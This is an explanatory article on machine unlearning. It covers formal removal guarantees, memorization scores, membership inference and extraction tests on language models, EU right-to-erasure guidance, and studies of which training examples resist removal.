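# Uneven forgetting in machine unlearning, and how to verify removal for each example

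## What does it mean to remove one example from a trained model?

Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. A developer may want this because someone has asked for their data to be deleted, because some training labels were wrong, or because an attacker planted some of the data. Deleting a file from the training archive does not change the model, because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) already reflect that file. Retraining from scratch without the file solves the problem but is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

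The forget set contains the examples that the developer wants to remove, which may be a single photograph or thousands of documents. The retain set contains all other training examples. The original model was trained on both sets, while a retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The retrained model is the usual standard of comparison because nothing in the forget set can have influenced it. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes it as the field's de facto gold standard, despite the different emphasis in the paper's title.

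### Matching a distribution of models

Training depends on a random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so retraining with different seeds produces different weights. Requiring the unlearned model to have the same weights as a retrained model would therefore set a standard that retrained models themselves do not meet. Measuring the distance between the two sets of weights does not help much either. Hayes and colleagues point out that nobody knows how small this distance should be, and that two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, because reordering the units inside a network does not change its output.

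The formal definition avoids the difficulty by comparing what two procedures produce over many runs. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, take it from earlier work inspired by differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can change the result of a computation. Let μ be the distribution of models that come from retraining on the retain set, and ν the distribution of models that come from the unlearning procedure. The procedure is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible models,

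μ(B) ≤ e^ε · ν(B) + δ  and  ν(B) ≤ e^ε · μ(B) + δ.

The set B can stand for any property, for instance "all models that label this photograph correctly". *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains ε as a multiplicative margin of error and δ as an additive one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 10% of retrained models have must appear in about 9% to 11% of unlearned models. Unlearning is exact when both are zero, which makes the two distributions identical, and approximate when the guarantee is looser.

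For neural networks, according to Zhao and colleagues, the only known exact solutions retrain the model or some part of it. Approximate methods need far less computation, but their ε and δ are in general unknown, so developers have to rely on experiments. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) ran statistical tests against the exact standard, and every approximate method in the comparison produced a different distribution from retraining. The paper treats this as a flaw in the standard as much as in the methods, and proposes testing whether the unlearned models are close to the retrained ones relative to their distance from the original. Neither version of the test can show whether a particular example was removed, because two distributions of models can differ in any behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the removed data.

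### The target value of a single example

A narrower standard is based on predictions instead of weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses "retrain equivalence" to mean that an unlearned model must behave like the retrained model on any test input. Applying this requirement to one removed example and one measurement gives a number that a tester can check.

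The measurement is usually the loss, the penalty that training is designed to lower. For a classifier, it is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a low loss means a confident and correct answer. Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.05 on a certain photograph. A tester trains a batch of models without the photograph, each with its own seed, and finds a mean loss of 2.0, which becomes the target for unlearning, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Now suppose one unlearning method leaves the loss at 0.6 and another raises it to 6.0.

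| Model | Loss on the photograph | Probability of the correct label | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 95% | 4.9 standard deviations below |
| Retrained (mean) | 2.0 | 14% | none |
| Unlearned, first method | 0.6 | 55% | 3.5 standard deviations below |
| Unlearned, second method | 6.0 | 0.2% | 10 standard deviations above |

The first method under-forgets. It raises the loss on the photograph twelvefold, but the loss is still lower than in retrained models. The second over-forgets, giving the correct label a probability near zero when a model that had never seen the photograph would give it a modest one. In either case, an observer who knows the target value can tell that the photograph received special treatment.

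A wrong answer on a removed example does not prove that unlearning succeeded. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) states that if a model retrained without the example predicts it correctly, the unlearned model should too. Retrained models still predict many removed examples correctly. A clear picture of a cat, in a collection with thousands of similar cats, may have a loss of 0.05 in the original model and 0.06 in retrained ones, so there is almost nothing to remove. The memorization score measures this gap as the drop in a model's rate of correct predictions on an example when training leaves that example out.

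### Guessing what was in the training data

In ordinary privacy research, a membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Unlearning needs a different comparison, which Hayes and colleagues set up as a game. A challenger trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and then tosses a coin to pick either a forgotten example or one that was never in the training data. The attacker receives that example and the unlearned model, knows both the training and unlearning procedures, and has to say which kind of example it is. If unlearned and retrained models had the same distribution, no attacker could do better than chance.

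A failed attack does not prove that an example was removed, because an attack can fail simply because it is weak. For example, a crude rule might flag any example with a loss below 1.0 as training data. It flags the photograph with a loss of 0.6 but misses the one with a loss of 6.0, even though the second loss is much further from its target. An attack that used a separate rule for each example, based on that example's target value, would flag both.

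Testers also have to choose how to score an attack. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because an attack can be nearly useless on most examples but very reliable on a few. Testers therefore usually fix the false positive rate, the share of never-seen examples that the attack wrongly flags, at a low figure such as 1%. They then report the true positive rate, the share of removed examples that it correctly flags. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 removed and 1,000 never-seen examples, with a cutoff at which it wrongly flags ten of the never-seen ones. If it flags 80 of the removed examples, its true positive rate is 8%, eight times what guessing would give. Its overall accuracy is 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

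The formal definition limits such results. If a procedure satisfies it with ε = 1 and δ = 0, any rule that flags a given example in 1% of retrained models can flag it in at most 2.7% of unlearned models, because B can be the property "the rule flags this example".

### The main families of method

Five approximate families and one exact family recur in the experiments on unlearning. Zhao and colleagues describe the approximate ones.

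- **Fine-tuning on the retain set** continues training on the examples that stay and relies on the tendency of neural networks to lose their fit to data that no longer appears in training.
- **Gradient ascent on the forget set** runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the loss on the removed examples rises; by itself it tends to do serious damage to the rest of the model, so later versions combine it with training on the retain set.
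- **Relabelling** trains the model to give the removed examples new labels, typically random ones.
- **Distillation**, in the method SCRUB, trains a student model to imitate the original model on the retain set and to depart from it on the forget set.
- **Sparsity** methods fine-tune on the retain set with an added penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.
- **Exact retraining of data shards** splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose part held the example.

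Sharding, which Hayes and colleagues credit to Bourtoule and colleagues, gives a guarantee that the other five methods lack. It also needs a dataset large enough to train an accurate model on each part, and when removal requests are spread across many parts, the computation needed approaches that of full retraining. The approximate methods do not use any example's target value, because finding it would require the retraining they are meant to avoid.

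### How the purpose sets the pass mark

For privacy, errors in both directions do harm. If a model was trained on a clinic's records, knowing that a person's record was among them reveals something about that person's health. *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026), a study of unlearning and privacy law, describes attacks that compare a model's predictions before and after unlearning to find out whose data the developer removed. These attacks sometimes identify a person more confidently than an attack on the original model alone, so removal can expose the person who requested it.

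A publisher who wants a novel removed from a language model is concerned with under-forgetting, which may leave the model able to reproduce passages of the book. A loss far above the target value doesn't harm the publisher, though it may harm the developer if the model also gets worse on other text. The same asymmetry applies to dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon, but there even the retrained model may be too lenient a standard. If other documents in the retain set contain the same information, a model trained without the forget set will still learn it. Hutson and colleagues note a similar problem with copyright and personal data, where a model can generate something close to a removed item by combining what it learned from other data.

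Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) would keep the word for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the baseline, and treats changing a model's outputs as a useful but separate goal. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* instead calls the removal of influence "untraining" and reserves "unlearning" for a separate problem. Both positions are compatible with the practical point that a test designed for one aim does not show that the other has been achieved. For example, a model that refuses to discuss a document may still reveal that the document was in its training data.

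### The right to erasure

In the European Union, legal pressure to remove data from models comes mainly from the right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Each person exercises this right individually against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate their work, examined in 2025 how organisations handle such requests; 32 authorities took part and 764 controllers responded. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and scientific research. Its advice on back-up copies recommends that controllers verify an erasure and be able to demonstrate it.

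Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that a model can contain personal data even if nobody designed it to provide such data. Velli (2024), commenting on that opinion, notes that if the processing was unlawful, a person can request erasure and an authority can also order it on its own initiative. The law firm CMS writes in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that an authority can order the model to be retrained.

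The most detailed guidance comes from the French authority, the CNIL. In January 2026, its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) confirmed that erasure applies to any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models trained on public sources. It names retraining as the most effective response and allows controllers to collect requests and retrain periodically. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends output filters, which leave the data in the model. Cost can justify a refusal, for example when a public figure asks for erasure from a language model that properly describes public figures' roles. The guidance adds that requests controllers may refuse today could become binding as unlearning techniques improve. It also warns against careless use of blacklists, because a filter that blocks particular names can change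 the outputs enough to reveal who objected, much as over-forgetting does.

In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, the EDPB (2026) wrote that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current techniques. For sensitive categories such as health or political opinion, it described unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if algorithms become able to guarantee that specific data is deleted. European regulators have therefore not ruled out approximate unlearning, but they do not yet accept it as erasure.

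Legal scholars disagree about how much a person can demand. Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, contrast the CNIL's position on cost with Juliussen and colleagues' argument that Article 17 supports a request for full retraining because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. Under either view, the claim belongs to an individual. If a company unlearns the records of a thousand people and the procedure works for 990, ten people still have their data in the model. Graßhoff and colleagues observe that a measure of a model's overall tendency to leak may not be enough to answer one person's request, and that controllers who use approximate methods have no standard way to verify the result.

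## Why do models memorize some examples more than others?

How much there is to remove differs from one example to the next, and the memorization score measures that amount. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for a training algorithm A, a training set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without i]

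Here h is the resulting model, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the seed.

If 98% of models label a clear picture of a cat correctly when it is in the training set and 97% do when it is not, its score is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01. A picture of a cat mislabelled "dog" can score much higher. If 95% of models answer "dog" when the picture is in the training set, but only 5% do when it is not because they learn the right answer from the other cats in the data, its score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The score is based on agreement with the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Feldman treats a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

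The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 100% of its training images right and 75% of new ones therefore has an average score of about 0.25. The average would be the same if every image scored 0.25 or if a quarter of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

### The long-tail argument

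Feldman argues that a training algorithm would be less accurate if it ignored odd examples and learned only general patterns. A class like "bird" is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail are rare. Many of the rare ones contribute a single example to the training set. If the algorithm cannot work out that example's label from the rest of the data, it can only fit the example by memorizing it.

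The benefit of memorizing an example depends on how common its subpopulation is. In a training set of n examples, a subpopulation that makes up about one in n of all images will probably appear again, and memorizing one label improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. A single example is not enough to determine which case applies. Ignoring all isolated examples would also discard the useful ones, which together make up a substantial share of a long-tailed distribution.

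The same reasoning applies to a mislabelled example with nothing similar around it, because the recorded label is still the best guess. It doesn't explain why networks also fit examples like the mislabelled cat above, whose true label the algorithm could infer from other cats. Feldman's explanation is that most benchmark datasets have few errors, mainly on atypical examples, so developers end up with algorithms that memorize aggressively.

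Feldman also calculated how much error increases without memorization. The calculation assumes 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 possible items under a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then items that appear only once, and an algorithm that does not fit its data well has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

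That figure no longer has a valid proof. *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* (Assylbekov and Takhanov, 2026) gives a counterexample to the theorem behind it. The theorem assigns each misfitted item a minimum cost based only on how often the item appears in the sample, but the counts of the other items are also evidence of how common it is. In an example with three possible items and three draws, the theorem's cost for an item drawn once is 0.3317. If a second item took both remaining draws, the correct cost is 0.3302, so an algorithm that errs only on such samples has a lower cost than the theorem's minimum. In another family of three-item examples, the theorem's cost is over 1,200 times too high at 32 draws, although the samples that produce this discrepancy become rarer as the number of draws grows.

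Assylbekov and Takhanov also prove a replacement result for correctly labelled data, in which misfitting an item adds error equal to the probability that the item comes up again, given the whole sample. Failing to fit a rare example therefore still increases error, but by how much is an open question for Zipf and other long-tailed distributions.

### Evidence from image classifiers

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument by estimating the score of every training image in three datasets. On ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs, about 32% of the images scored 0.3 or higher. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of images were left out at random. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, 18,099 images (36%) scored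 above 0.25. Memorization played a much smaller role on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class.

The difference between 3.4 and 2.6 points is modest. Feldman and Zhang found stronger evidence by tracing the effect of individual images. In CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorized training image raised the accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the whole test set from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. Of those 888 images, 774 depended on a single training image, as the long-tail argument predicts. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, an artefact of how people collected the data, but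 more than 80% of the pairs were more weakly linked.

More recently, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trained an image classifier with a penalty on memorization, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. The classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. In larger classes, the penalty sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes did not. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) offers a theoretical reason: with more examples of a subproblem, an algorithm can average out their random details and needs to memorize fewer features of each one.

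A model is therefore likely to memorize the most about people who have few others like them in the training set. Their data may also be the hardest to remove, since Zhao and colleagues found that memorized examples are harder to unlearn.

### Extractable and counterfactual memorization

Researchers usually measure memorization in language models by whether a model can reproduce its training text. In the standard test, the model receives the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from a training document and must continue with exactly the other 50. A newer version calculates the probability of that continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, the continuation's probability is only about 0.5%, so a high value is unusual unless the model has memorized the passage. Text that a model reproduces in such a test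 is called extractable.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies Feldman's comparison to text. A document's counterfactual memorization score is the share of its tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the share that models not trained on it predict correctly. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Among the news articles, a notice written in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a student's suspension scored 0.28. Two template-like notices about stock options scored 0.04, because such texts have many near-copies, so leaving one out makes little difference. Some very difficult documents, such as badly formatted text, also scored low, because even the models that trained on them predicted them poorly.

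The two measures can therefore disagree. A famous quotation is easy to extract, but its counterfactual score is low if it appears in many documents. A private letter could have a high counterfactual score even if no prompt makes the model reproduce it word for word. According to *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), the measures differ because those based on reproduction apply one fixed cutoff to all text, while counterfactual measures adjust to how predictable each string is without training on it. A deletion request concerns what one document contributed, so the counterfactual measure fits it better, while extraction fits a complaint about what a model can output.

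Extraction tests also need a baseline, because a model can complete predictable text it never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, prompted OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, with Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When the test required only 10 tokens to match, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the passages it could not have trained on, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. When the test required 50 tokens to match, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

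### How unevenly models memorize books

The most detailed measurements within single models come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. They chose the other half by hand, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, and counted it as extracted if the model, given the first half, assigned the exact second half a probability of at least 0.1%.

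Only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. Extractable passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and 12.5% of *Beloved*, but most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. Starting from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book, with the researchers' code supplying only the chapter headings.

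Models that had all trained on Books3 also differed in how much they memorized. The table shows the share of two books that each model could reproduce in 50-token pieces with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Repetition probably explains part of this pattern, since text from popular books recurs across the web. Memorization also varied within books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but one stretch of about 45,000 characters was largely impossible to extract, regardless of prompt length.

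Extracting a passage from a model also does not show which document the model learned it from. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete text in four small parts of Coates's book, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model probably saw these quotations in other sources, so deleting the book from a training set would not remove them.

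Estimates of how much a model has memorized depend on the test. The extractable share of *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the example of a passage that a model has a 14% probability of reproducing exactly, and at least a 36% probability if near-copies count.

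In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues replaced the 0.1% cutoff with a separate one for each book. They set it using a later book by the same author, published after the model was trained, and counted a passage as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and a single passage of *Killer Instinct*. Some of these passages would take more attempts to extract than anyone could ever make. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* can be extracted word for word. The paper therefore reserves "extractable" for text that both exceeds the cutoff and appears within a realistic number of attempts.

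### Why one number per model says little about one item

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 675 megabytes for the largest model they trained, which has 1.5 billion parameters. This figure limits the total but does not show which documents are memorized. Similarly, an author cannot use the 0.6% average for Llama 3.1 70B to find out whether the model has memorized a particular novel. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, conclude that one cannot generalize about memorization even across the training data of one model. According to the 2025 study of books, class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization because the facts differ between authors and even between books by the same author.

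An example's memorization score in one model may not hold in another, because Feldman's formula depends on the training algorithm and the rest of the training set as well as on the example. Feldman and Zhang found that different image networks of similar accuracy memorized largely the same CIFAR-100 images, but the language models in the study of books agreed much less. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 6% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B, though nobody outside Qwen's developer knows whether that model trained on the full book.

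### Why the score is expensive to estimate

Estimating the score for one example requires retraining the model without it many times, because each run gives only a right or wrong answer. It takes on the order of 100 runs to bring the standard deviation of the estimate below 0.1, or about five million runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

Feldman and Zhang reduced the number of models needed by training each one on a random 70% of the data. Every model can then help estimate the score for every example, whether or not it trained on that example. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, so each image was in about 1,400 training sets and missing from about 600. The estimate is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image. Because it is an average over random subsets, it can differ from the score for the full training set, which may contain more images similar to the one being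 scored.

Feldman and Zhang tried to save more computation by training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset, because most of the memorization was already in the earlier layers.

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is impractical, so *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, uses only two, each trained on a different half of the data. The difference between their predictions on a text is an unbiased estimate of the text's counterfactual score. The estimate is noisy because it depends on one random split and one training run per model.

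Other methods avoid repeated training by using a proxy for the score. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) describes one proxy based on the curvature of the loss around an example and another based on how quickly and reliably the model learns the example during training. Zhao and colleagues found that both correlate strongly with the memorization score. A proxy that correlates strongly across a dataset is useful for ranking examples, but it can still be badly wrong about the one example someone asks to have deleted.

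## Which examples resist removal?

A high memorization score means an unlearning method has a lot to remove, but it does not show whether the method will succeed. Methods can also over-forget examples that hardly affected the model. Most later studies of this problem start from experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who built several kinds of forget set from a classifier's training images and compared each unlearned model with one retrained without those images.

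Their measure, the "tug-of-war" score, multiplies three comparisons:

ToW = (1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_retain) × (1 − d_test)

Each d is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, on the forget set, the retain set and a test set of new images. A score of 1 means the two models are equally accurate on all three. If they differ by 20 percentage points on the forget set, 2 on the retain set and 5 on the test set, the score is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.74. Over-forgetting lowers the score as much as under-forgetting.

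### Forget sets graded by memorization

For the first experiment, the researchers ranked all training images by memorization score. They made one forget set from the 3,000 lowest, one from the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and one from the 3,000 highest. The table gives the tug-of-war scores on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. SalUn is a relabelling method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

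| Method | Low memorization | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Sparsity | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Random relabelling | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| SalUn | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The original model scores 0.99 on the low-memorization set without any unlearning, because retrained models label those images correctly too. On the high-memorization set it scores only 0.23, because it still gives the recorded labels while retrained models mostly do not. The methods in the next four rows all do worse as memorization rises. The pattern also held on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. That experiment used the model's average confidence in the correct label during training as a proxy for the memorization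 score, because it takes less compute.

The two relabelling methods do best on the highly memorized images. Training on wrong labels lowers accuracy on any forget set. Retrained models also have low accuracy on highly memorized images, so the two results end up close together. On weakly memorized images, where retrained models are usually right, relabelling over-forgets and scores well below doing nothing. The exception therefore depends on where the target happens to lie, and it is weak evidence that relabelling is better at removing memorized content. (Zhao and colleagues built a remedy called RUM on this contrast, which splits a forget set by memorization and can treat each part with a different method.)

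They also counted the images on which the unlearned and retrained models gave different predictions. They reported disagreement of roughly 3% to 5% for low-memorization sets and 7% to 15% for high-memorization ones, and called these rates modest. These percentages must be shares of a much larger collection of images than the forget set. The original model's score of 0.23 implies an accuracy gap of about 75 percentage points on the highly memorized images, so it must disagree with the retrained model on at least three quarters of them, but its reported disagreement is only 7.3%.

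### Forget sets graded by entanglement

The second property is entanglement, which describes how mixed the forget and retain sets are in the model's internal representation. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in the layer just before its output. The entanglement score compares the spread within the two sets with the distance between them:

ES = (V_R + V_S) / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²]

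V_R and V_S are the variances of the embeddings in the retain and forget sets, μ_R and μ_S are the sets' mean embeddings, and μ is the mean embedding over all training images. When the two sets' embeddings overlap, their means are nearly the same, so the denominator is small and the score is high.

The formula does not show which images to pick for a given score, so Zhao and colleagues ranked the images by their distance from the overall mean. The 3,000 most distant formed the low-entanglement set, and images further down the ranking formed the other two. On CIFAR-10 the three sets had entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

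Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low one. On CIFAR-10, the tug-of-war score fell from 0.95 to 0.91 for fine-tuning, from 0.78 to 0.62 for SalUn and from 0.77 to 0.44 for random relabelling. With a different network on Tiny-ImageNet, the score for fine-tuning fell from 0.94 to 0.68.

Part of this decline probably comes from memorization. In the same Tiny-ImageNet test, retrained models labelled 94% of the low-entanglement set correctly but only 33% of the high-entanglement set, so unlearning also had more to remove for the highly entangled images. On CIFAR-10, the average memorization score rose from 0.08 in the low-entanglement set to 0.39 in the high-entanglement set. Zhao and colleagues argue that the two properties are distinct because each entanglement set contains images from the whole range of memorization scores, and sets graded by memorization do not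 rank in the same order by entanglement. This shows that the scores measure different things, but isolating the effect of entanglement would require forget sets with equal memorization and different entanglement.

The proposed mechanism also fits some methods better than others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling one image wrongly makes the model mislabel its close neighbours in the retain set too. In the high-entanglement test on CIFAR-10, random relabelling did lower accuracy on the retain set to 92%, but SalUn kept it at almost 100%. SalUn's low score on that test came almost entirely from over-forgetting, as its accuracy on the forget set was 41%, compared with 77% for retrained models.

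### Removing one image at a time

An erasure request may concern a single record, and a result for removing 3,000 images may not hold for removing one. In *Instance-Level Difficulty*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2025) removed individual images from classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. They used gradient ascent, gradient ascent with retain-set training, SCRUB and SalUn. Their success score is the harmonic mean of how much the model's probability for the removed image's label changed and how well the model kept its predictions on test images, so it is low if either part is low. The score doesn't use a retrained model.

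They tested six possible explanations of difficulty, and four of them tracked the success score:

- **Tolerance of performance shift** is the damage to other predictions by the time the model changes its answer on the removed image.
- **Distance of parameter shift** is how far the weights have to move for that change.
- **Number of unlearning steps** is how long the method has to run.
- **Resistance to membership inference** is whether an attack still identifies the image as training data afterwards.

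On SVHN, the success score correlated most strongly with test accuracy after unlearning (rank correlation above 0.98 for every method except SalUn), but this is partly built in because performance on test images is one of the score's two components. The correlations with parameter shift (between −0.57 and −0.81) and with the number of passes through the unlearning procedure (between −0.36 and −0.85) are more informative. For the three methods other than SalUn, hard images needed larger parameter changes and more passes. The score's relationship with membership inference was noisier, and was absent for SCRUB.

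SalUn did not follow the pattern. On SVHN, successful removal correlated with larger parameter shifts (0.36) and longer runs (0.44), while on CIFAR-10 both correlations were weakly negative. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a hard image may depend on a small group of identifiable units, which a targeted method can change without much effect elsewhere. SalUn's results do not support their claim that the factors are independent of the algorithm.

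Developers also can't use any of the four factors to predict which images will resist removal, because all four become known only during or after unlearning. Two other factors could be measured beforehand, but neither was clearly related to success. These were the image's distance from the decision boundary (how much the image would have to change before the model gave it another label) and its similarity to the remaining training images.

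The result on similarity seems to contradict the finding on entanglement. The two experiments differ in scale, however. Removing 3,000 images from the middle of the data can disturb many neighbours, while removing one may disturb very few. Their standards differ as well. The probability of an image with many lookalikes in the retain set should barely fall, but the success score used for single images rewards a large fall anyway. (Exact and near copies raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

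Rizwan and colleagues argue that the average embeddings used in earlier work may fail to capture how the data are entangled, which is a fair criticism of a score based on two means. They also argue that memorization strength depends on the unlearning algorithm, but this objection does not apply to the memorization score, which involves no unlearning.

### Ease of learning is a poor guide

*On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training records can predict how hard an example is to remove, either because easily learned examples are also easily forgotten or because the reverse is true. The experiments use convolutional networks and transformers on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a collection of film reviews. The learnability measure reflects how quickly and consistently training reduces an example's loss. Removal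 difficulty is measured as the number of unlearning iterations needed to bring the example's estimated influence below a fixed threshold.

Across 60 runs, the rank correlation between how easily a model learned an example and how hard it was to remove was weak and inconsistent, at about 0.2 or less in either direction. At 0.2, ease of learning accounts for about 4% of the variation in how examples rank by difficulty of removal.

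The influence estimate uses the standard approximation that deleting an example moves the best-fitting weights by roughly H⁻¹g/n. Here g is the gradient of the loss on that example (how that loss changes as each weight changes), H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and n is the number of training examples. Pan and colleagues use the length of H⁻¹g as their sensitivity score. An example can therefore have a large influence because its gradient is large or because the gradient points in a direction where the loss surface is nearly flat.

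Their conclusion that the examples easiest to fit are "often hardest to delete" is stronger than these results allow, because a correlation near zero means that ease of learning predicts very little about difficulty of removal. Another of their measurements suggests the opposite. On CIFAR-10, examples associated with sharp curvature in the loss surface were harder to learn (a correlation of −0.42 with learnability) and harder to remove (0.57 with removal cost). This agrees with the finding that atypical, highly memorized images are the difficult ones to remove.

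### Why the studies disagree

Several studies reach the opposite conclusion, that memorized examples are easier to remove. *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 high-risk images, which a membership inference attack identified especially reliably, with 100 random ones. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the model labelled 49% of the high-risk images correctly and 90% of the random ones, so the paper concluded that high-risk images are easier to forget.

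Their own retraining results suggest a different reading. Retrained models labelled 52% of the high-risk images and 82% of the random ones correctly, so the large drop was mostly what removal should produce. Fine-tuning's accuracy differed from retraining's by 3 percentage points on the high-risk images and 8 on the random ones, while gradient ascent's differed by 18 and 13, so neither group was consistently easier to remove. Zhao and colleagues also saw accuracy fall furthest on highly memorized sets, but they compared the results with retraining and drew the opposite conclusion.

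*LoReUn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counted an image as forgotten if the model mislabelled it after unlearning. Images with a low loss in the original model were hard to forget by this criterion, and those with a high loss were easy. Many low-loss images are probably typical ones that a model retrained without them would still label correctly. The paper's proposed weighting scheme gives the most weight to low-loss images, so it risks over-forgetting them.

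*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) gives a theoretical version of the disagreement. It studies gradient ascent on the forget set combined with training on the retain set, starting from weights where the original training has settled. If the loss surfaces of the two sets curve in similar directions, the opposing updates tend to cancel and the weights stay where they are, but the weights can move away if the surfaces curve in different directions.

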